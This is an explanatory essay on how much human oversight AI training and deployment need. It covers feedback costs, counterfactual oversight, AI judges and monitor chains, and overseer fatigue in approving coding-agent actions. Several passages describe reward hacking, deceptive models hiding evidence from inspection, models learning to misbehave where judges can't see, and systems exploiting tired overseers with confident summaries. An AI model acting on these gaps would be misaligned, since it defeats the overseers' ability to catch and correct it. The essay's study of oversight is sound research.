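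The overseers saw under 1% of the agent's behavior. In the Atari experiments, according to the paper's appendix, each clip lasted 25 timesteps, so 5,500 pairs of clips cover at most 275,000 timesteps. The agent trained for 50 million timesteps, so the overseers saw at most about 0.55% of them. At 15 timesteps a second, watching the whole training run would have taken more than 900 hours.

Christiano and colleagues estimated that the labor cost about $36, at the US minimum wage, and the computing about $25. A comparison cost about 0.7 cents and a timestep of training about 0.00005 cents, so k for a human overseer, the cost of consulting a person relative to letting the agent take another step, was roughly 14,000. Labor and computing would have cost the same at one comparison for every 14,000 timesteps, but the experiment used one for about every 9,000.

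The researchers concluded that reducing the number of labels further would bring diminishing returns, because human labor already cost about as much as computing. That was true for this task, which a contractor could learn by playing the game for five minutes. An expert at $100 an hour would cost $500 for the same five hours, or 20 times the computing bill.

Overseers who judge faster may also judge less well. On most of the games, human answers worked about as well as, or slightly worse than, the same number of simulated answers based on the true score. But on Qbert, a game about hopping between colored blocks, the agent trained on human feedback never learned to beat the first level. Christiano and colleagues suspected that short clips of Qbert are confusing and hard to evaluate. Longer clips give more context but take longer to judge.

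The timing of the answers also mattered. Contractors worked at uneven rates, which may have left some parts of a game with too many labels and others with too few. One simulated robot, Hopper, progressed irregularly because a single contractor departed from the usual labeling schedule.

In another test, Christiano and colleagues collected all the feedback at the beginning of training. As the agent learned, it reached situations that the early clips didn't cover, and the reward model captured only part of what mattered there. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events. The researchers called such behavior "bizarre" and concluded that people generally need to give feedback while the system learns.

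The number of questions per timestep fell by design, roughly halving whenever the number of timesteps doubled. For Atari, the planned rate at the end of training was about an eleventh of the initial rate. The reward model also learned from only the latest 3,000 answers, so that old answers would not outweigh new ones. This is fairly good news for continual feedback, because the overseer can do less as the system improves. But the experiment ended when training did, so it didn't measure how much feedback the agents would have needed afterwards.

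### Fewer labels for language models

Two papers from 2026 make a similar case for giving language models feedback during training. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of using choices between pairs of answers. The offline method collects all the choices on answers from the original model before training. The online method updates both the reward model and the language model after every 64 choices. The best online version also looks for pairs of answers whose comparison would teach the reward model the most. With fewer than 20,000 choices, it matched offline training on 200,000.

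Asghari and colleagues also projected a 1,000-fold reduction in the number of choices needed, from a billion to a million. This extrapolates well beyond the 200,000 choices in the experiment. A simulator made those choices instead of people, using a larger model that had learned from real human feedback. It turned its scores into choices with the same formula that the reward model uses to predict them, so the choices may fit the reward model's assumptions better than real people's would.

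The simulator also answered immediately. At 64 choices per round, 20,000 choices take more than 300 rounds, and people would have to answer in each one before training could continue. If a comparison took a minute, one person would need about 333 hours. A team of 64 could finish in a little over five hours, but all of them would have to be available whenever a new round began. Online feedback saves labor but restricts when people can work, whereas they can label an offline dataset whenever it suits them.

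*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) examines work that takes much longer to judge. Experts can still evaluate the model's output in these cases, but the model produces it too quickly for them to judge all of it. In one experiment, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 learned to write 1,000-word plans for alignment research experiments. A weaker automated grader scored most of the plans. At intervals, an expert wrote detailed feedback on new plans, and the researchers retrained the grader on that feedback.

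This matched the results of training directly on the expert's scores, with a tenth as many expert evaluations. In a second experiment, a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, learned to write short stories. The method achieved the full improvement with a third of the evaluations, and about 80% of it with a twentieth. With no expert feedback for the grader, the models achieved 39% of the possible improvement on the plans and 8% on the stories.

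Training directly on the expert's scores took on the order of 100,000 evaluations. At ten minutes per plan, a researcher would need almost 17,000 hours, or about eight years of full-time work. Even with a tenfold saving, the evaluations would take about ten months. To avoid this workload, Ye and Benton used a stronger model in place of the human expert, so their experiment measures how many evaluations the method saves but not how well people would do them.

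They also found that a grader trained only on the expert's numerical scores was much easier for the model to exploit than one that also learned from written feedback. The expert therefore writes fewer evaluations but has to put more into each. In a less resource-intensive version of the method, which gave the grader new instructions instead of new training, the expert used most evaluations to choose between graders and check whether the model had begun to exploit them.

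It is less clear how much human time a system can save by choosing its questions well. Asghari and colleagues relied on such choices for part of their gain, but Ye and Benton found that picking samples expected to be informative was no better than picking at random. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues found that asking about the clips on which their reward models disagreed most made some results worse.

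### What human feedback costs now

Companies that train language models buy much of their human feedback from specialized vendors. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026 text), a smaller contract for preference data costs about $500,000 and might run for six weeks. The buyer expects to throw out a larger share of the early batches than of later ones because of quality problems. Lambert thinks companies have likely spent millions of dollars on data that never went into a final model.

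The schedule is also slow. The vendor delivers data in weekly batches, and buyers have to book weeks ahead for workers in high-demand fields such as mathematics and coding. Six weekly batches allow about six rounds of feedback, compared with the 300 or more in the online experiment. Lambert stresses that the answers people compare should come from a recent version of the model, so a delay can make the data stale. Companies can get faster feedback by showing their own users two answers in a chat and asking which is better, but then they have less control over who is judging.

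Estimates of the total cost vary widely. In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang compared the total 2024 revenues of major data-labeling companies with the computing costs of training six leading models from that year. The revenues were about 3.1 times the computing costs. This ratio probably overstates the human share, because the revenues include data for other projects, while the computing costs cover only the final training runs.

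They also compared data and computing costs for two individual models. For MiniMax-M1, they assumed that paying a person to label about 140,000 training examples would cost $100 per example, or $14 million in total, compared with $500,000 for computing. For SkyRL-SQL, a model that writes database queries, they estimated $60,000 for data and $360 for computing. The $100 is a guess, but even at $10 the data would cost more than the computing in both cases.

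Barber and Denain came to a different conclusion in a newsletter from the research organization Epoch AI. They interviewed 18 people about reinforcement learning environments, the simulated workplaces and coding projects now used to train language models. Each task typically costs $200 to $2,000 to build, and training on it takes an estimated $2,400 of computing. Anthropic reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over a year, but OpenAI's computing budget for research and development in 2026 was projected at around $19 billion.

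| Case | Human work | Computing | Human cost divided by computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Atari agent (Christiano and colleagues) | $36 | $25 | 1.4 |
| Leading models of 2024 (Zhu and Kang) | Revenues of labeling companies | Final training runs | 3.1 |
| MiniMax-M1 (Zhu and Kang) | $14 million, at an assumed $100 per example | $500,000 | 28 |
| SkyRL-SQL (Zhu and Kang) | $60,000, at an assumed $100 per example | $360 | 167 |
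| One task in a training environment (Barber and Denain) | $200 to $2,000 | $2,400 | 0.08 to 0.8 |

The rows measure different kinds of work. The 2017 contractors judged each pair of clips themselves. In the newer environments, people write the task and set up a grader that scores every attempt. The grader is usually automated, such as a set of software tests or a language model that follows a scoring guide. The amount of human work now depends on the number of tasks rather than on how often the model acts.

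Nobody outside the companies knows how much of the training signal still comes from people. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. In *Lecture 8*, a 2026 lecture based on the textbook, he calls collecting and processing this data the most opaque part of this stage of training.

Automated graders still need repeated human checks. Barber and Denain's interviewees named reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task, as a top concern. Models have searched for published solutions or looked up later versions of a coding project that already contained the fix. One founder of a company that builds environments said guarding against this takes "many many iterations", so people still have to watch what the model does and correct the grader.

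## Can a model stand in for an overseer who is absent?

Automated graders keep working after the people who built them have left, and so did the Blocker in *Trial without Error*, but someone had to come back when they went wrong. Nobody can be available for every choice of a system that makes a million decisions a day, so several researchers have asked how much of the overseer's job a model could take over.

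### The human in the counterfactual loop

Paul Christiano's answer, in Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*, was to have the system do what it predicts a person would have told it to do, and to ask a real person only rarely. Whenever the system needs human feedback, it goes through these steps:

1. It flips a biased coin, which comes up heads with a small probability such as 0.001%.
2. If the coin comes up heads, it sends the case to a person with the relevant context. The person can answer long after the system has acted.
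3. Whichever way the coin lands, the system predicts what the person would say if consulted.
4. It acts on that prediction as if the person had really said it.

So the person doesn't control even the decisions the coin selects. Their answers give the system something real to predict and show how accurate its predictions are.

A system that makes a million decisions a day and has a 0.001% probability of consulting someone on each would do so about ten times a day. At half an hour per answer, that is five hours of work. Answering a question about every decision would take 500,000 hours, a full day's work for 62,500 people. Even if each consultation cost 14,000 times as much as a decision, roughly the ratio in the Atari experiments, the consultations would add only 14% to the cost of running the system.

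Like Arthur, the approval-directed agent, the system predicts careful judgments, because the person can spend hours on each answer. Christiano pointed out that a group could take the person's place, and gave a whole democracy as an extreme example.

One of Christiano's two reasons why the probability can't fall to zero is that people need practice, since someone who steps in once a century may have forgotten what to do. He considered this a very weak requirement because one person can oversee many machines. If a warehouse has 1,000 machines that each make 1,000 decisions a day and consult someone only once every 100 days, their shared overseer still gets ten questions a day.

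The system also needs training data. A sophisticated system may need little, because it can learn about its overseer in other ways. Someone who hears "Please be careful with those boxes" can guess that the speaker would object to a plan that involves dropping them. A weaker system may have to ask its overseer regularly, though many similar systems can share the answers.

Christiano argued that if the predictor is strong, any failure arises either because the system predicted the overseer wrongly or because the overseer would have made the same mistake. The loop can therefore make up for an overseer's absence but not for incompetence. *Counterfactual Human Oversight* (2023), the Future of Life Institute's summary of Christiano's research project on the idea, lists both problems: wrong predictions of the operator, and domains too complex for the operator to reason about unaided.

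A system with a weak predictor will make some mistakes that a person would have caught, but it might still do better than a person who has to decide quickly or under emotional pressure. Christiano suggested testing this by recording the circumstances of some decisions, letting people think about them at length, and checking whether the AI or a hurried person had come closer to the considered verdict. The test seems fair for the kinds of decisions recorded, but a system could pass it and still fail on other kinds.

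### Sampling cases after deployment

Christiano thought the counterfactual loop, though it looks odd, was close to ordinary machine learning. Developers usually label some data, train a system on it and then deploy the system. The deployed system is exposed to distribution shift, and it may have learned patterns that held only in the training data. In Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano argued that developers would ideally keep labeling a random sample of the cases that come up in use, and keep training the system on them.

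The system makes its decision before the coin flip determines whether someone will label the case. As long as the system can't predict which cases will be labeled, it can't treat them differently from the others. Christiano concluded that if it behaves well on the labeled cases, it must behave well on the rest. He expected this precaution to be overkill in most applications, and doubted that researchers would ever need a cryptographically secure random number generator to choose the cases.

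Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, stressed another condition, that the system's output must not influence the label. The overseer in the loop should therefore answer before seeing the system's prediction. If the overseer tends to agree with the system, the system's predictions will match the overseer's answers even when they aren't good.

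A larger error-free sample is stronger evidence that errors are rare. When *n* random checks find no errors, an error rate of up to about 3/*n* is still plausible at 95% confidence. If ten checks a day for a year (3,650 in total) find no errors, the error rate could still be about 0.08%, or roughly 820 bad decisions a day in a system that makes a million. That rate would be excellent for sorting email but alarming for approving bank transfers.

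### Shifts and rare cases

If conditions change between consultations and some of the system's decisions become bad, the system will make an average of 100,000 bad decisions before the coin selects one, however common they are. This takes about ten days if 1% of a million daily decisions are bad, and one day if 10% are. The overseer then has to recognize the problem, and the system may need many more examples to correct it.

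After a change, a system may behave poorly for a while, but it will adapt if its developers keep retraining it on new data. Christiano made explicit in *low stakes alignment* that the total cost is small only if no single decision matters much. For example, 100,000 bad decisions cost $1,000 at a cent each, but $10 million at $100 each. Dai also warned that a system built with current techniques might perform very badly, and possibly maliciously, while adjusting.

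A good predictor can shorten this period. If it has information about the change and can infer why the overseer would care, it can adjust its predictions before anyone labels a new case. A change is most dangerous when the system doesn't detect it or can't infer why it matters.

Rare cases are harder. A kind of case that comes up 100 times a day among the million decisions would come up 36,500 times in a year, but there is a 69% chance that the coin would select none of them. The system would then have to work out what the overseer thinks about such cases from answers about other things.

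In a reply to Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015), a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described how this could go wrong. In his example, a person can look into ten barrels but the AI cannot. The first nine contain red balls, and each time the person says "red". The AI predicts "red" for the tenth barrel too, but its balls are white. The prediction is reasonable given the data, but to the person it is an obvious and serious mistake. Yudkowsky thought people should stay in the loop because such cases are possible.

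Small errors can also add up over many predictions. Yudkowsky imagined an important remark that a person would make in about one out of 100 rounds of instructions. A system that predicts the most likely instructions will be right in the other 99 rounds but will always leave out the remark, which could be catastrophic. Designers could have the system sample replies in proportion to their probability, so that the remark appears about as often as it would with a real person. That requires accurate estimates for unlikely replies, but ten answers a day provide little evidence about anything much rarer than one in 100.

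A rarely consulted overseer also lacks the history that a constant one would have. Someone who has answered 99 questions may answer the next one differently from someone who has seen none of the earlier ones. The system can provide a summary of what happened, but the overseer has to read it and trust that nothing important is missing.

Yudkowsky mostly accepted the logic of Christiano's argument that a system able to reliably predict its operator at every critical point could probably manage with very little human involvement. But he expected that most systems people would want to build could not predict their operators that well. They disagreed largely about how good the predictions would be, and random sampling can't settle that for very rare situations.

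### Mistakes that nobody can undo

The person in the counterfactual loop may answer after the system has acted, which is too late to prevent the mistake under review, though the answer can help prevent the next one. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies irreparable mistakes in a model where an agent can ask a mentor what to do. Each decision has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent's overall chance of avoiding it is the product of these probabilities.

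If every decision carries a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophe, the chance of getting through a million decisions without one is below 0.005%. Raising that chance to 99% would require a risk of about 1 in 100 million per decision.

Plaut and colleagues proved that, in general, an algorithm must either keep asking the mentor constantly or face near-certain catastrophe. But they also showed that if an agent could learn the mentor's way of acting where mistakes are recoverable, it can learn it safely even where they are not. Over time, it asks less often and does almost as well as the mentor.

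The agent asks different questions from those a coin flip would select, though. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) describes the basic idea as acting alone when the situation is close enough to relevant ones the agent has already asked about, and otherwise asking for help. The agent can't rely on its own track record because it sees only whether a catastrophe occurred, not how likely one was, so it can't tell a lucky escape from a safe decision.

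This is a much better rule than a coin flip for the tenth barrel, if the agent can tell that the barrel is unusual. But someone has to be available before the agent acts, so the overseer can no longer answer hours later. The mentor's way of acting is also fixed in this model. If people change their minds, familiar situations can need new answers, and the agent would have no reason to ask for them.

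*The Concept of Criticality in AI Safety* (2022) instead proposes that an agent break a task into smaller goals and ask an operator's permission only for those that could do serious harm, leaving the operator free to do other work between requests. This catches dangerous decisions even in familiar situations, but only if the system measures potential harm correctly. A system could combine the two rules and still use random sampling to look for problems that both miss.

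### How often a person has to update the objective

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out a condition on the timing of human updates. In their model, a person cares about several features of the world, which compete for limited resources, but can mention only some of them in the robot's objective. They proved that, under fairly broad conditions, a robot that keeps pursuing any fixed, incomplete objective will eventually make the person worse off without limit.

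The example is a recommendation system whose designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The objective includes only revenue and engagement, because they are easier to measure. The table adds invented starting values to show what happens as the system optimizes.

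| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Score on the objective | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best point | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The objective works well at first because revenue and engagement are scarce, so a little more of them is worth a lot. After the true value peaks, it falls while the score keeps rising. The loss stops at 14.1 only because the illustration doesn't let diversity or well-being fall below zero.

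Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then let the person look at the world at regular intervals and either change the objective, keep it or switch the robot off. These checks alone guarantee nothing, because in the worst case the robot could destroy a huge amount of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue before the first one. The safest choice is therefore to switch it off immediately.

The guarantee needs three further conditions:

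- The robot is efficient, meaning that it gives up diversity or well-being only to get more of what the objective mentions.
- At every update, the person puts into the objective the features that currently matter most for the resources they use.
- The robot changes the world slowly compared with the time between updates.

For any starting point that meets the second condition, there is a region around it in which a higher score means a higher true value. The person has to return before the robot can leave that region. If it extends *r* units in every direction and the robot moves at most *v* units an hour, the longest safe interval is

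*r* / *v*.

With a region of 2 units and a speed of 0.1 units an hour, the person has to update the objective at least every 20 hours. When the robot reaches the best point in the table, all four features matter equally, so the guarantee no longer holds and the person should switch the robot off.

The theorem's interval varies between systems, because the size of the region depends on the current state of the world and on the person's preferences. The person also has to see the whole state and know which features matter most, so an overseer who gives updates on time but has poor judgment gets no guarantee. The robot must also not interfere with the updates.

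A model could try to make the updates when the person is away. But if it learned from a period when revenue was scarce, every example would show the person asking for more revenue. The model would have to predict, without an example, that the person would want something different once diversity was nearly gone. This is the same problem as the tenth barrel, although the recommendation system's mistake may be reversible if the person comes back soon enough.

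### Checks tied to changes in the model

Developers can also schedule oversight by the model's stage of development instead of by time. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) described intermittent oversight as part of a plan based on iterated amplification. A person answers questions with the help of the current model, and developers train the model to imitate these answers. They then repeat the process with the improved model.

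Whenever the assisting model changes, the person uses it to inspect the model in training. They look for deception and other catastrophic behavior, using inputs designed to provoke failures and tools that examine the model's internals. Hubinger thought the inspections had to be frequent enough to catch deception as soon as it appeared, because a deceptive model might hide the evidence and become much harder to inspect.

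Tying checks to these changes ensures that the overseer is at least as capable as any system the model has learned to imitate. The model could still become more capable than those systems, and even a stronger overseer might fail to find what a model is hiding. Hubinger also noted that the plan would become impractical if models rarely passed their checks.

In this plan, the human doesn't have to answer every training question. The model can answer in the person's place a fixed fraction of the time, or more often when it is more confident. As in the counterfactual loop, replacing a person with a prediction saves human time. But if substitution depends on confidence, the questions the model gets confidently wrong are among the least likely to reach a person.

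Developers can't use inspections during training to predict how the world will change afterwards. A model that passed its last inspection can still meet new situations in use, so inspections have to continue in some form after deployment.

### AI judges and monitors

Developers have increasingly used other models to do the continuing checks. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) gives Google DeepMind's reasons. Even if people with AI assistance could judge any single action correctly, it would cost too much to have them judge every action of a very powerful system during training, let alone after deployment. A limited amount of careful oversight will probably make the system behave well on average, but it can miss rare failures.

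An AI judge is a model that evaluates another model's behavior in place of a person. During training, its verdicts help shape that model. After deployment, it monitors the model and can trigger automatic safeguards or human review (UK AI Security Institute, *Technical primer*, 2026).

The judge has to use little enough compute to review a huge number of actions, so it is typically weaker than the system it oversees. It also has to be most reliable in unfamiliar situations, because training has already taught the system to behave well in common ones. But a weak judge is least likely to assess unfamiliar situations correctly.

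Shah and colleagues therefore wanted judges to recognize their own uncertainty and ask for guidance. A monitor that uses little compute can check everything and pass suspicious or unclear cases to a model that uses more, which passes the hardest ones to people. Like the rule of asking for help in unfamiliar situations, this depends on the ability to recognize what is unfamiliar. Shah and colleagues acknowledged that language models are uneven at reporting their uncertainty.

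A hypothetical example shows how much reviewing time such a chain could save. Suppose 10 out of a million daily actions are harmful. A monitor that is cheap to run flags 10,000 actions, including 95% of the harmful ones. A stronger model then sends 100 of these to a person, including 90% of the harmful actions it receives. At five minutes per action, the person spends a little over eight hours a day reviewing and sees 8.55 harmful actions on average. If they reviewed 100 random actions a day instead, they would find a harmful one about every three years.

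But 1.45 harmful actions a day never reach the person, and the person doesn't know that. If the person checked ten random samples a day, finding the first missed action would take about 190 years on average. To measure such a low rate of failure, developers have to create test cases. Shah and colleagues suggested slightly altering real data to include known failures, then checking whether the judge flags them. The results are limited by how well the developers can imagine what a failure might look like.

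A judge's blind spots do more damage in training. The system learns from the judge's verdicts, so it may stop behaving badly, or it may only learn to behave badly in ways the judge can't detect. Developers can't tell which from the verdicts alone. Shah and colleagues recommended testing the finished system with methods that weren't used to train it.

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) found that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

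Even a correct warning doesn't help much if nobody is there to act on it. The simplest automatic response is to block the action and wait for someone to arrive. That works for a suspicious email, but a self-driving car heading for a wall has to do something else immediately. Shah and colleagues considered switching to a safer but less capable system, but that system may be unable to handle a situation the more capable one created. They proposed periodic drills in which the fallback system takes over.

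## Do overseers stay attentive?

A chain of monitors that passes 100 suspicious actions a day to a person works only if the person reads them carefully. The early alignment proposals mostly assumed that overseers would do so, or treated lapses as random mistakes.

### Random errors and one-sided errors

The reward model of Christiano and colleagues allows for 10% of answers being random. Half of these are right by chance, so they add only a 5% error rate when one clip is obviously better. They also average out because they don't consistently favor either clip.

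Tired or deferential overseers make mistakes that mostly point the same way. Suppose people compare sound work with work that only looks good at a glance, and that they pay no attention in a fraction q of the comparisons. If an inattentive person picks at random, the share of answers that favor the sound work is

1 − q/2,

which stays above one half unless nobody ever pays attention. If an inattentive person always picks whatever looks better at a glance, the share is

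1 − q,

which falls below one half once people are inattentive more than half of the time.

| Share of comparisons without attention (q) | Answers favoring the sound work, if lapses are random | Answers favoring the sound work, if lapses favor the surface |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 90% |
| 40% | 80% | 60% |
| 60% | 70% | 40% |

With one-sided lapses (the last row), a majority of 100 comparisons would favor the worse work about 97% of the time, and a majority of 1,000 would practically always favor it. More labels would only increase the reward model's confidence in the wrong answer. Hiring more people doesn't help either if they all get tired and approve what looks fine. Someone has to recheck the labels carefully, as *Trial without Error* did.

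### What studies of supervision had already found

Psychologists measured lapses of attention long before anyone trained a reward model. In 1948, Norman Mackworth published experiments prompted by wartime radar operators who missed submarines. Participants watched a pointer step around a blank clock face once a second and pressed a key whenever it jumped two steps at once, which happened 12 times every half hour. They missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half hour and more than 25% in each later one. People who rested for half an hour between half-hour watches did not get worse.

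*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarizes research on what psychologists call the vigilance decrement, in which people detect less as the signal becomes rarer and the watch gets longer. That is a problem for anyone labeling the behavior of a well-trained agent. Someone who watched the careful Pong agent for 111 days would probably miss many of the rare catastrophes they were meant to label.

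Lisanne Bainbridge's essay "Ironies of Automation" (1983) is an argument about industrial control rooms, not an experiment. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch for failures. But even a motivated person can't concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. An automatic alarm can monitor the plant instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working. The operator also gets less practice running the plant by hand, and needs that skill most when the automation fails.

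In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey covered two related problems. Complacency means checking an automated system too rarely, usually because other tasks compete for attention, and automation bias means relying on a system's advice instead of looking for evidence oneself. In one of the experiments behind the review, participants flew a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automated system watched the engine. They caught about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant and about four-fifths when its reliability kept changing. They had much less trouble when watching the engine was their only task. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that both problems affect experts as well as beginners, and that training and instructions don't prevent automation bias.

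The models of the overseer in the early alignment proposals do not include these findings. The assumed 10% chance of a random answer is the same in the first hour of labeling as in the fifth. The formula for human time in *Trial without Error* allows 0.8 seconds for each observation, however many the person has already seen. In the off-switch game, the chance of a mistake depends on what is at stake but not on how often the robot has asked.

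### How often people approve agents' requests

AI agents now put many people in the position of Bainbridge's operator. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code has a manual mode in which it asks for permission before it runs a command or changes a file on the user's computer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%.

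Anthropic attributes high approval rates partly to approval fatigue, in which people scrutinize actions less as they approve many, mostly harmless, ones. But a high approval rate doesn't prove fatigue, because if 97% of requests are harmless, a perfectly attentive overseer would also approve 97% of them.

A better test includes a request that nobody should approve. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding task, and partway through each session replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

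The fall from 17% to 5% looks like fatigue, although people who click through quickly may be more likely to reach 50 requests. But even the testers who had seen few requests missed about 83% of the dangerous commands, so fatigue can't be the main reason for the misses. The testers weren't working on their own projects, and may have cared less about the damage than an ordinary user would. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it published the study to explain why an automated check would replace manual approval as the default.

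People did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). Participants without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions and spent about 8 seconds on each decision.

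The two experiments used different people and tasks, so the gap between 13.6% and 59.6% can't be put down to a single cause. One plausible cause is how often something was wrong. Yan's participants faced an unwanted action in more than a third of their decisions, whereas Anthropic's testers faced one dangerous command in a whole session. Real work is more like the testers' session, because most of what a coding agent does is harmless.

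Many users turn the requests off. In Anthropic's data, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent approve its own actions, often because the alternative was to answer hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request didn't include enough information. For example, a request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains, which even a fully alert user can't judge from the name.

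### Experience and risk awareness

Experienced users manually approve less and interrupt more. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns for people with around 10 sessions to about 9% for more experienced users. A turn is the agent's work from when it starts until it stops.

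Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users check every step before the agent takes it and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but an interruption doesn't show that the user was looking for danger. Users most often interrupted to give the agent missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). In another 17%, they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

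Other research gives more reason to doubt that overseers stay attentive. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, but 64% often approved at least one type of action, such as internet access, destructive commands or reading secret files, without looking closely.

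Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were not significantly less likely to approve its actions without close review. Among them, 61% often approved some type of action this way, compared with 67% of other developers. Code review can't make up for unreviewed actions, because a command that deletes data or exposes a password may leave no trace in the finished code.

Awareness of the risks didn't seem to help either. Of the developers who knew of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained when Wu and colleagues accounted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavier users might both hear about more problems and approve more requests. The answers are self-reported and can't show causation, but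 they give little support to the idea that warning people is enough.

People may also have good reasons to look less closely. The participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) adjusted their checking to the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. Someone who skims a throwaway script and reads a change to a payment system line by line is using their attention well. But some participants didn't notice at the time that they were checking less, so they can't have chosen to. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving rather than growing trust. Developers who relax controls because users keep approving could therefore be treating approvals given out of exhaustion as evidence of safety.

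### Attention as a limited budget

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models what happens if every request uses up some of the overseer's attention. A program called a guard gives each of an agent's actions a risk score from 0 to 100. It allows actions that score below a threshold and sends the rest to a person. Lowering the threshold sends more actions to the person, who gets more tired. If ℓ is the number of actions the person has already reviewed, the chance that they judge the next one correctly is

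r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)).

C is the person's capacity, the number of reviews they can do before they begin to tire. After that, each review lowers their reliability by 2 percentage points, until it reaches 20%. With a capacity of 25, reliability is 100% through review 25, 50% after 50 reviews, and 20% from 65 onwards.

An example with invented numbers shows why sending the reviewer a moderate number of actions can be safest. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions, 10 of them dangerous, and the reviewer has a capacity of 25. If the guard sends all 200, and the dangerous ones are evenly spread, about 6 of the 10 get through because the reviewer is tired when most of them arrive. If it sends 40, including 8 dangerous ones, the reviewer misses about 0.5 on average, which makes about 2.5 with the 2 that the guard let through. If it sends only 10, including 4 dangerous ones, the reviewer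 catches all 4, but the other 6 go ahead.

Turan tested the idea on 125 coding-agent actions, chosen to include many hard cases. Turan had labeled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. Fixed rules scored the clear cases and a language model scored the others. Turan then simulated different thresholds and counted how many of the 83 actions not labeled safe went ahead without being caught.

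| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard sends everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending every action to the reviewer was less safe than the best policy in all three cases, but the best policy still sent most of them. The guard was poor at telling dangerous actions from safe ones in this difficult set, so it couldn't send far fewer without letting dangerous ones through, though a better guard could.

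No human reviewed anything in this experiment. The fatigue comes from the formula, and Turan says the result follows from assuming that reviewers tire in this way. The study also had a language model label the actions while playing a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic one and one who was strict about rules. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe, and the cautious one called 45 safe. Agreement among the three was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If real reviewers disagree as much, some apparent lapses of attention will be differences of opinion about risk.

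Anthropic's tester study is a rough check on the formula. The testers got worse as requests piled up, as the model assumes. But Turan's reviewer starts out perfect, while the testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands at the start. If real users are like them, preventing fatigue would raise the chance of catching a dangerous command from 5% to 17%, which is still very low. Reducing the number of requests would help much more only if it also made people read each one more carefully.

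The formula also leaves out recovery, so reliability only falls. Mackworth's participants, however, kept up their performance when they had regular breaks. An organization whose reviewers take turns could therefore send them more actions than the simulation suggests.

### When oversight wears down the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's irony to AI agents and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent's user has to do their own work while also acting as its safety inspector. They have to follow the agent's plan, tool choices and reasoning, which appear faster than they can read. As they do less of the work themselves, they also lose the skill and knowledge of the situation needed to step in.

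Training could make this worse. Developers often use approvals and user satisfaction as signs that a system is working. If a tired overseer approves confident summaries without checking them, training on those approvals rewards confident summaries. The system would then produce more of them, making careful checking even less likely. This is the one-sided error from the start of the section, except that the system learns to cause it. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a risk but don't measure it.

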